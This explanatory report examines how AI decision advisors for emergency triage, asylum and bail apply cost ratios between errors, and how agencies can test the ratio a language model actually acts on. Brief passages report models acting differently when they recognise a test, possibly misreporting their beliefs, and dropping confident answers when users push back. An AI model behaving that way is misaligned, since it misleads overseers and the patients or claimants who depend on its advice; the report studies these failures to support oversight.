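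When the European Commission considers adding new uses to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk AI, it must consider how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. It may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The list already includes systems for examining asylum claims, triaging emergency patients and assessing the risk of reoffending. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

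An April 2025 memorandum from the US White House budget office, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply with its requirements, which are to test the AI, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The definition is based on how significant the effects are and does not separate reversible effects from irreversible ones. An appeal is a good remedy for a wrongly refused payment, but it may come too late for someone who has already been deported.

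All three sets of rules can put a human in charge without evidence that the human makes better decisions than the advisor. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that many asylum systems lack resources, train their decision-makers too little and face political pressure, which makes a human a weak safeguard. The rules would protect people better if they also required agencies to measure how often reviewers make each kind of error.

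A more precise approach is to require review only before a harmful action. Chatham House describes a 2017 case in which the European Court of Justice examined an agreement to share airline passengers' data with Canada. The court said that a person had to re-examine any case flagged by automated screening before the authorities acted against the passenger. Canadian and Australian immigration officials have also explored automating only neutral or favourable steps in visa applications. This approach suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, because software could grant protection in a strong case but never refuse it. The remaining applicants could still suffer if they had to wait much longer, or if officials treated the lack of automatic approval as a reason for suspicion.

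### Queues, and what happens to the person meanwhile

A patient can wait much longer for a review than the fifteen minutes it takes a doctor to do it. Suppose 20 patients arrive at an emergency department each hour at irregular times. The advisor defers 30 percent of them to two doctors, who can each review four patients an hour. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 19 minutes. If arrivals rise to 25 an hour, the average wait rises to nearly two hours, although the doctors can still just keep up. Beyond about 27 an hour, the queue grows without limit.

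Long queues also tire reviewers. Singh and colleagues warn that heavy workloads can increase reviewers' error rates, but they hold those rates constant in their calculations. In the example, reviewing a patient with a 15 percent risk saves about 0.32 units of harm if the doctor is wrong one time in ten, but only 0.08 if the doctor is wrong one time in five.

One suggested response to staff shortages is to let the model make more errors so that it defers fewer cases. This reduces the reviewers' workload but puts patients at more risk. The department should instead keep its cost ratio and have doctors review the patients for whom a review prevents the most harm. These are the patients closest to the 9 percent threshold, rather than those at highest risk. It should refer the other patients above the threshold without waiting for a review, and record how many patients below it missed a review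 they should have had.

The decision to defer should also account for the harm from waiting. Suppose the delay adds 2 units of harm for a patient with a true emergency, and the doctor is wrong one time in ten. The range of emergency probabilities that warrants review then shrinks from 4–32 percent to about 6–15 percent. If the delay adds 4 units, only patients with a probability of about 8–10 percent should wait for the doctor. An advisor can't apply these limits unless it knows the current waiting time.

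An agency has to decide what happens to people while they wait for a human to review their cases, and the interim arrangement should normally risk only the less harmful error. A clinic can start transferring a patient to hospital and let the doctor cancel the transfer within a time limit, after which it goes ahead automatically. A removal from the country should never go ahead because a time limit has passed. The claimant should stay, preferably outside detention, until an official has examined the case.

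## Getting a language model to act on a stated cost ratio

A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually gets advice that no doctor has checked, so the advice has to reflect how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. This is harder with a language model than with a conventional risk score, because the model can recommend something without stating a probability that a developer could apply a threshold to.

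### The ChatGPT Health stress test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that answers health questions and advises people how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only the symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The service had to answer all 960 prompts with one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the symptoms at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians independently set the correct level for each vignette, or two neighbouring levels if either was reasonable.

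In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52 percent, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But all 64 responses concerned two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The service underrated 28 of the 32 asthma cases and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it underrated none of the 128 cases. With these included, the miss rate is 33 in 192, or 17 percent. The 52 percent figure is evidence of a serious weakness when the danger depends on how an illness is developing, but it is not an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

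The service's explanations suggest that it often had the right evidence. In the asthma case, its explanation mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing. But the service recommended waiting, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

### Poor judgement of risk or reluctance to refer?

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues reused the vignettes to find out whether the problem was in estimating risk or in deciding what to do about it. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three reasoning settings. One was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the service. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and whether the patient should go to the emergency department in another.

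The four models in the main comparison ranked patients well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Counting borderline cases as emergencies too lowered the scores to between 0.88 and 0.94.

The decisions varied much more. ChatGPT Health caught 48 percent of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10 percent of other patients. With no costs stated, the other models in the comparison caught 94 to 100 percent and needlessly referred 12 to 28 percent. Among the 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and made about 51 needless referrals. A model at the worse end of both ranges would have missed about 4 emergencies and made about 143 needless referrals. If a needless referral counts as one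 unit of harm and a missed emergency as 10, ChatGPT Health's errors total 381 units and the other model's total 183. ChatGPT Health does less harm than that model only if a missed emergency is less than about three times as bad as a needless referral.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of the undertriage. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as costly as a needless referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in needless referrals.

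They could not reproduce the service, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. They also caution that the threshold explains only part of the gap. At the same rate of needless referrals, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, and changing the cost ratio cannot close that difference. The improvement after prompting supports this, because lowering the threshold alone would also have added needless referrals. It suggests that some of the earlier decisions were inconsistent, as well as based on too high a threshold.

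Another reason for caution is that the models all favour catching emergencies by default, whereas the service leaned the other way. Its hidden instructions may explain the difference, but so may the form of the question. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for one of four levels, and the service also recommended too much care for 65 percent of the patients who could have stayed at home, usually by one level. The researchers suspect that it tended to choose the middle of the scale. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish that tendency from a preference against referral.

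Newer models still miss some emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots the same 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems and let them answer freely. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 8 percent of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 percent and Grok 4.1 in 22 percent. The prompts didn't state any costs or ask for probabilities, so the results don't show whether these chatbots need better medical judgement or a different threshold for recommending urgent care.

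### Stating the ratio in the prompt

The simplest way to set a ratio is to write it into the model's instructions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tried seven ratios, ranging from 1:100, where a needless referral is 100 times as costly as a missed emergency, to 100:1, the reverse. In each prompt, they gave the cost of both errors and asked the model for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They then estimated which ratio best explained the model's choices, given its stated probabilities.

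| Model | Reasoning | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Any setting | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 | On | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 | Off or minimal | Hardly changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Any setting | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

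A dampened response like that of the Claude models can matter a lot when the agency wants an extreme ratio. Suppose a hospital asks for 100 to 1, which puts the threshold at about 1 percent, but the model acts on 20 to 1, which puts it at about 5 percent. In the running example, the hospital wants to refer the 600 patients with a 2 percent risk, but the model would send them all home, including 12 with an emergency. At the hospital's ratio, sending them home does 1,200 units of harm, while referring them would do 588.

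Dampening also limits the damage if someone types the ratio the wrong way round, because a model that followed the reversed ratio exactly would send home nearly everyone with an emergency. But an agency can catch that error by checking its own settings, while it can't easily correct a model that changes its instructions by an unknown amount.

The researchers also gave the models the threshold, such as 9 percent, instead of the two costs. The results were similar, so the weaker models' difficulty probably wasn't in converting costs into a threshold.

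Prompting needs no training data, and anyone at the agency can read the instruction and challenge it. But most of the models tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a model could refer the wrong patients even if it followed the ratio perfectly.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The developer can instead ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare it with a threshold. To choose the threshold, clinicians at the hospital first review a sample of local cases and decide which were emergencies. The developer then gets the model's probability for each case and, for every possible threshold, adds up the errors, weighted by the hospital's cost ratio. The software uses the threshold with the lowest total.

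This can compensate for poor calibration. Suppose a model reports 20, 40 and 80 percent for the three groups in the running example, whose real risks are 2, 15 and 60 percent. All three figures are above 1/11, so a hospital that treated them as the real risks would refer all 1,000 patients and cause 883 units of harm. From the reviewed cases, the hospital would find that any threshold between 20 and 40 percent reduces the harm to 415 units, because it sends home only the lowest-risk group.

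A threshold of 30 percent would normally imply a cost ratio of about 2.3 to 1, although the hospital's ratio is still 10 to 1. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also put the adjusted ratio in the prompt. Keeping it in the software, next to the hospital's real ratio, would be clearer, because a doctor who read "2.3" in the prompt would think the hospital cared much less about missed emergencies than it does.

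The method works only if higher reported risks mean higher real risks. If the model gives a risk of 40 percent both for chest pain with a real risk of 15 percent and for confusion with a real risk of 2 percent, no single threshold can separate them. Weaker models also give probabilities within a narrow range, which leaves fewer places to set a threshold. The relationship between reported and real risk has to stay stable, so the hospital should review new cases regularly and whenever the developer updates the model.

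Yamin, Kelly and colleagues think a modest sample of reviewed cases is enough, but that depends on where the threshold falls. A random sample of 200 patients from the running example would include only two or three emergencies from the lowest-risk group, too few to tell whether the hospital should refer that group. An asylum agency rarely has confirmed outcomes to correct the model's probabilities, but it can still apply its threshold outside the model, where officials and courts can see it.

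### Training a model to follow the costs

Some agencies can't send files to a large commercial model, for example because the data must stay on their own computers. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues studied whether small models that can run locally could learn to apply stated costs. They used six models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They made 200 short written cases from records in 20 public datasets, in fields such as medicine, finance and education.

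For each case, researchers asked a model for a probability five times and averaged the answers. They then presented the same case with different costs and asked for a probability and a decision. The costs appeared in eight forms, including an insurance purchase, a bet, and a choice between a certain payment and one that depended on the outcome. Each form implied the same threshold without stating it.

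When the models gave short answers, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just reported. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the reported probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. With a threshold of 9 percent, a shift of that size can reverse the recommendation for a low-risk patient even if the model then applies the rule correctly. A developer who applies a threshold outside the model should therefore ask for the probability before mentioning any costs.

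The researchers fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on examples that paired a model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it. If a model had put a student's chance of dropping out at 30 percent and the threshold was 9 percent, the correct answer was 30 percent and "intervene", whether or not the student dropped out. This teaches a model to act consistently with its estimates but doesn't make them more accurate.

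Training models to give short answers reduced contradictions in every condition. For five of the six models, the error rate on subjects missing from the training data was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The training carried over less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the training data left out a whole type of presentation, the models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of the decisions that used it.

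Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar presentations of the problem, where three of the six models made errors in fewer than 2 percent of cases. But on entirely new types of presentation, three of the six did worse than they had before training, when the researchers had only asked them to reason step by step. The models seem to have learned to handle particular forms of the problem better than they learned the general rule.

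An agency that fine-tunes a model should use the same wording in training and in practice, and repeat its tests if anyone rewrites the prompt. The study covers only two-way decisions with two costs, without the option to wait for evidence or pass a case to a human. For a hospital with reviewed cases, a threshold outside the model is simpler, easier to revise and less dependent on wording. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the model must make the decision itself, for instance because the costs differ from case to case and appear only in the text.

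### Noticing that a cost is missing

A model that follows stated costs can still make mistakes when someone forgets to state them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this by removing the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative, or both from half of the problems. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how many minutes the intervention takes, so the model couldn't detect the gap from the prompt's length. The correct response was to report a probability, name any missing cost and make no decision.

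Before training, models giving short answers correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was missing, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. A model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored 50 percent. After training, the smallest Gemma model scored 85 percent and the other five scored at least 93 percent. But these models still made the wrong decision in 12 to 27 percent of the problems that stated both costs.

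The researchers then divided the work between two models. The first checked whether a problem included both costs and, if it did, passed the problem to the second, which was trained only to make decisions. For five of the six models, the pair gave fully correct responses in 88 to 99 percent of cases. For the sixth, the pair's rate was within two percentage points of the single trained model's.

Refusing to decide is sensible inside an agency, where a caseworker can report the fault and someone can supply the ratio. It's less suitable for a patient at home, who may take the lack of a recommendation as a reason to wait. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. A public health chatbot needs such a default, because a frightened patient shouldn't have to choose a cost ratio before getting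 advice. In asylum work, the equivalent default would be never to recommend removal when the ratio is missing.

### Developers' rules on irreversible actions

Companies that build language models also publish general rules for them, and some of these cover irreversible actions, using words instead of ratios. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells models to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones" and to choose easily reversible steps where possible (OpenAI, 2025). Before taking a step it can't undo, a model should consider precautions such as saving a backup or doing a trial run. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them.

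OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rule on side effects moved from root level, where nobody outside OpenAI could override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

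Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution, a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, is central to their training. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as wanting models to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". When an action is irreversible, this approach largely leaves the model to decide how cautious to be. That might be connected with the Claude models' dampened response to extreme cost ratios, but the triage study didn't test the cause.

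Unlike a cost ratio, a verbal rule can cover situations for which nobody has set a ratio, and it can direct a model towards a third option, as in the email example. But it doesn't specify how much caution is enough. An advisor with a ratio of 5 to 1 and one with a ratio of 50 to 1 could both claim to take special care over irreversible harm, yet only the second would refer a patient with a 5 percent risk. An outsider can check the advisor's decisions against a number much more easily than against an instruction to be careful.

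OpenAI's rule on side effects also mainly concerns what the model itself does, such as deleting files or sending emails. A model that tells an official that a claimant would be safe at home takes no irreversible action itself, even if the official then removes the claimant. The newer wording about foreseeable consequences fits this case better but sets no threshold. The 2025 edition also required models to default to inaction if two root-level rules conflict, which suits removal decisions better than triage.

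An agency should therefore restate the general rule in its own terms, specifying which action is irreversible, what the cost ratio is, and what to do when information is missing. In OpenAI's system, it should put these details in the developer's instructions, which take priority over the user's, so that a caseworker under pressure can't override them in conversation.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution. ChatGPT Health had a safeguard that was supposed to show people in crisis a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it using prompts about a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The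 helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only the patient's symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

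## Testing which cost ratio a model acts on

A hospital can tell a language model that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral and still get advice that follows some other ratio. The hospital can check which ratio the model follows by comparing its decisions with its own probability estimates. The implied cost ratio is the one that best explains the decisions, given those estimates.

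### Running the test

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used a version of this procedure in their triage study:

1. Collect cases like the ones the model will handle, including plenty near the intended threshold.
2. For each case, open a new conversation and ask for the probability of an emergency, without mentioning costs or actions. Ask several times and average the answers.
3. In a separate conversation, present the same case with the prompt the hospital will really use, and record the decision.
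4. Fit a logistic choice model, which is a curve giving the chance of referral at each stated probability.
5. Find where the curve crosses 50 percent and convert that threshold into a cost ratio.
6. Draw many random samples from the cases, refit the curve each time, and report the range that contains 95 percent of the results.

The curve has the form

chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·p))

It crosses 50 percent at p = −a/b. If t is this threshold, the implied cost ratio is (1 − t)/t.

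Suppose the hospital tells a model to use 10 to 1, and the fitted values are a = −8 and b = 20. The threshold is 8/20, or 40 percent, so the model acts on a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If its probabilities are accurate, it will send home the 300 patients in the running example who have a 15 percent risk. The total harm will be about 610 units instead of 415.

The steepness of the curve matters too. A model with a = −2 and b = 5 has the same threshold and the same implied ratio, but its decisions are much less predictable:

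| Model's own probability | Referred by the steadier model | Referred by the more erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.2 percent | 18 percent |
| 20 percent | 2 percent | 27 percent |
| 40 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | 98 percent | 73 percent |
| 80 percent | Nearly 100 percent | 88 percent |

The hospital should therefore also report how often the decisions match the fitted threshold. A better prompt might correct the steadier model, but the erratic one would send home about a quarter of the patients to whom it assigns a 60 percent chance of an emergency.

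The hospital should decide in advance what counts as a pass. If its doctors accept any ratio from 5 to 20, the whole interval for the model's ratio should fall within that range. A threshold interval of 35 to 45 percent corresponds to ratios between 1.2 and 1.9, so the model would clearly fail. The choice of cases affects how precisely the test can estimate the ratio. If a model refers everyone above 60 percent and nobody below 2 percent, and the sample contains no cases in between, its ratio could be anything from 0.7 to 49.

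The test doesn't need confirmed outcomes, so an asylum agency can use it too. If a model recommends protection only when it estimates the risk at more than 30 percent, it treats a wrongful refusal as 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful grant. The one-in-ten standard implies a much higher ratio, at least nine.

### Stated priorities and actual decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the method to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so the researchers estimated the cost of a missed diagnosis and the cost of a deferral, each relative to a false diagnosis. They also asked the models for these costs directly, in general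 and for particular patients.

The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probability, gave the decision the model had made:

| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs it reported for the patient | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 percent | 28.0 percent | 82.2 percent |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 percent | 57.9 percent | 74.6 percent |
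| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 percent | 60.4 percent | 61.3 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 percent | 32.4 percent | 73.1 percent |

The models' answers often overstated how much more heavily they weighed a missed diagnosis than a false one. A hospital that relied on those answers would think the models were more cautious than they were.

The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. For Llama, the inferred costs did only slightly better than the costs the model reported for each patient. A model that makes the same choice every time can also score well. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its inferred costs in 98.6 percent of diabetes cases and its reported costs in none, probably because it chose the same option almost every time. An agency should compare the score with that of a rule that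 always predicts the model's most common choice.

Even so, asking a model for its priorities does not verify them. Its answer is separate from its later decisions, and nothing makes the two agree. The researchers also asked what the costs *should* be, so a model could accurately describe good medical practice without describing its own behaviour. A hospital that gets the answer "20 to 1" still has to check which patients the model refers.

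By default, the models deferred nearly every case in some of the tasks, which put the fitted cost of a deferral close to zero. In triage, a model might treat a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless referral, and a doctor's review as a hundredth as bad as one. It would then defer every patient with a risk between 0.1 and 99 percent, and its decisions would give almost no evidence of how it weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals.

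The wording of the test may explain some of this, because models often copy examples. The default prompt included an example answer that began "Can decide: No", while the prompts that stated the costs or gave the true probability had examples beginning "Can decide: Yes". Adding a probability to the prompt also made the models more decisive, even when it was their own earlier estimate. With that estimate in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning matched its inferred costs in every case. A hospital should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use, including any example answers.

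Yamin, Tang and colleagues then stated the costs in the prompt and inferred the ratios again. Most ratios moved in the right direction, but some moved the wrong way, especially the ratio between missed and false diagnoses. DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to move too little, and Llama to move too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, though the researchers defined "near" loosely. If a model starts at 2 to 1 and the target is 16 to 1, any ratio between about 11 to 1 and 24 to 1 counts. Newer models followed stated ratios better in the triage study, but these results show why a hospital should check its own model.

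The inferred costs also helped predict harm. The researchers calculated how much each model's errors would fall if it switched from its default costs to those inferred after prompting. The predicted change had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual change, compared with 0.56 when they assumed that the model had adopted the stated costs exactly. The method partly guarantees the higher correlation, because both the predicted and actual changes depend on the decisions made after prompting. But it suggests that the disappointing results came mostly from models adopting the wrong costs, not from decisions that no set of costs could explain.

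### Does the model act on the probability it states?

The implied ratio is wrong if the stated probability differs from the one that guides the decision. Suppose a model acts on a cost ratio of 10 to 1 but reports twice the probability it acts on. It will start referring patients at a stated probability of 18 percent, and the test will give a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

Random errors are less of a problem. When Yamin, Tang and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, the typical change in the default ratios was at most 2.5 percent. A consistent bias, such as doubling every probability, doesn't average out.

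*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposed two ways to check the stated probabilities, using the same four tasks and models. One is to test whether the model's decisions help predict the outcome once its stated probability is known. Among patients with a stated risk of 20 percent, emergencies should be equally common in those the model refers and those it sends home. If they are more common in those it refers, the model has used information that its stated probability leaves out.

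All 16 combinations of model and task failed this check, but often only slightly. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15 percent for Llama.

The other check is whether the model becomes more willing to diagnose a condition as the probability it states for that condition rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were inconclusive, and Llama failed on fever. An asylum agency can use this check without knowing any outcomes. But the researchers acknowledge that a model could pass both checks while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

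Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to forecast real events, then showed them prediction-market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side its forecast favoured in more than 79 percent of cases, although most had bet sensibly on a coin toss. Even if a model reasonably revised its forecast because the odds were new evidence, any forecast between its original one and the market's would still have favoured the same side.

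Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent. Across the experiments by Pal and colleagues, the average correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency was 0.17. A hospital that has checked its model's probabilities against real outcomes therefore still has to check the model's decisions separately.

The evidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about which contracts to accept were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that stated confidence may mainly reflect how ready a model is to commit to an answer. In that case, it would fit the model's decisions well but still be poor evidence of the real risk.

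In the most recent study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred a single underlying belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers, but the share was much lower for weak models.

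For a strong current model, the stated probability is a reasonable basis for the test. With a weaker one, the agency could infer the model's belief from its answers to several questions, or apply the threshold outside the model so that the model's decisions no longer matter.

### Changing the stakes

Another check is to keep a patient's file the same and change only the costs, which should change some decisions but no probabilities.

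Probabilities vary a little even if nothing changes, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues measured this variation by repeating identical prompts. They compared the average of five probabilities given before the costs appeared with a single one given afterwards. The average gap due to chance alone is approximately

√(2/π) × √(s₁² + s₂²/5)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of repeated answers with and without the costs, respectively. If both are 5 percentage points, chance produces a gap of about 4.4 points. If the hospital observes an average gap of 6 points, the costs account for roughly √(6² − 4.4²), or 4 points.

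In the diagnostic tasks, repeated answers from GPT-5 with high reasoning typically differed by 9 points, and stating the costs raised the difference only to 11. For Llama, the difference rose from 10 points to 22.

A stable probability isn't enough for a pass, because the model may also fail to adjust its decisions to the cost ratio. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models' confidence hardly changed, but neither did their willingness to answer. When the penalty is 100 times the reward, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure, yet the models still answered almost every question.

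On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions matched their own stated confidence in only 12 to 62 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold outside the models, and all ten scored better.

### Changing the wording, the ratio and the person

A hospital can express the same threshold in several mathematically equivalent ways, but the choice of wording can change a model's advice. For a 10 percent threshold, Smolin and Wilder stated the percentage itself, described a missed case as nine times as costly as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained nine points if the condition was present and lost one if it wasn't. Of the three models whose thresholds they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the intended thresholds under all three wordings. The weaker Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B used different thresholds for different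 wordings. Models often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet.

The test should also cover several ratios. A model that ignores its instructions but acts on a 10 to 1 ratio by default would pass at 10 to 1 and fail at every other ratio. Ratios below 1 show whether the model will become less cautious when the agency tells it to.

A single implied ratio can also hide differences between groups. If a model refers men above a 9 percent risk of an emergency and women above 17 percent, it weights a missed emergency about ten times as heavily as a needless referral for men, but only about five times as heavily for women. The hospital can check for this by giving the model pairs of files that differ only in the patient's sex, then fitting a separate curve for each group.

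In asylum cases, the same test could compare nationalities. The probability of persecution may well differ by nationality, so a different recommendation doesn't by itself show unfair treatment. But the cost ratio should be the same for every nationality. If the model recommends protection when the probability of persecution is above 10 percent for one nationality but only above 20 percent for another, it gives less weight to wrongly refusing people in the second group.

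### Conventional models

With a conventional risk model, the agency can often work out the cost ratio from the threshold in the software and the weights in the training code. A threshold of 1/11 implies a cost ratio of 10 to 1 if the probabilities are calibrated, but 100 to 1 if the developer also counted each emergency ten times in training and didn't correct for it.

A ratio built into the sampling of a random forest, as in Philadelphia, is harder to determine. If the agency has later outcomes, it can estimate the ratio from cases just above the cut-off. If 5 percent of them turn out to be emergencies, the model is acting as if a missed emergency were 19 times as bad as a needless referral. This estimate is based on actual risk, but it needs enough cases near the cut-off to measure that percentage accurately.

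### What a pass doesn't show

A model can pass all these checks and still give dangerous advice if its probabilities are wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing games with hidden information, distinguishes acting consistently with a belief from having a well-calibrated one. An advisor that reports a risk of 7.5 percent when it is really 15, as in the earlier example, can apply a 10 to 1 cost ratio correctly and still send emergency patients home.

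The test cases may also be easier than real ones. A written vignette usually presents the important facts together, while a real patient may forget a symptom, contradict an earlier answer or argue with the advice. In another experiment by Pal and colleagues, models sometimes abandoned confident answers after a user said they were wrong. A model that refers patients at 9 percent in the test might not refer someone who insists that the chest pain is only indigestion. The hospital should include such conversations in its test cases.

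Language models also often recognise tests, and may behave differently when they do. A short vignette with two neatly stated costs looks like an exam question. An agency can make its test harder to recognise by taking old files in their original format, removing the names, and running them through the live system among ordinary cases. This puts no patient or claimant at risk, because nobody acts on the advice for an old file. The agency still can't be sure that the model hasn't recognised the test, even if the model never mentions one.

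## Checking what officials and agencies do with the advice

A hospital whose advisor applies the right cost ratio can still send too many emergency patients home, because staff decide whether to follow the advice. In the running example, an advisor with a ratio of 10 to 1 refers 400 patients, and the total harm is 415 units. Suppose nurses overrule half of its referrals in the group with a 15 percent risk, choosing no better than chance, and never overrule its advice to send someone home. Another 150 patients then go home, about 22 of them with an emergency, and the total harm rises to about 513 units, an increase that tests of the advisor would not detect.

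Staff can also accept a computer's advice without checking it as carefully as the decision deserves, a tendency called automation bias. Finding out which problem an agency has requires studying the final decisions as well as the model.

### A randomised trial with judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which the judge saw this recommendation in a random half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

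A false positive here means demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this error directly, because the judge didn't release the person on those terms. But random assignment lets the trial measure how the recommendation changes the number of these errors, even though the total is unknown, because both halves should contain about the same share of people who would behave well. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 people get a signature bond and behave well when the judge decides alone, but only 580 do when the judge sees the recommendation. The recommendation must then have led to 20 more needless demands for bail per 1,000 people, provided it affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

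The recommendation changed some decisions but had little effect on the overall use of bail:

| | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| Tool favoured cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57 percent) | 162 of 335 (48 percent) |
| Tool favoured a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (15 percent) | 70 of 613 (11 percent) |

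Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to agree with it, whether it was for or against bail. Seeing it had no statistically significant effect on needless bail, missed misconduct or the total number of errors.

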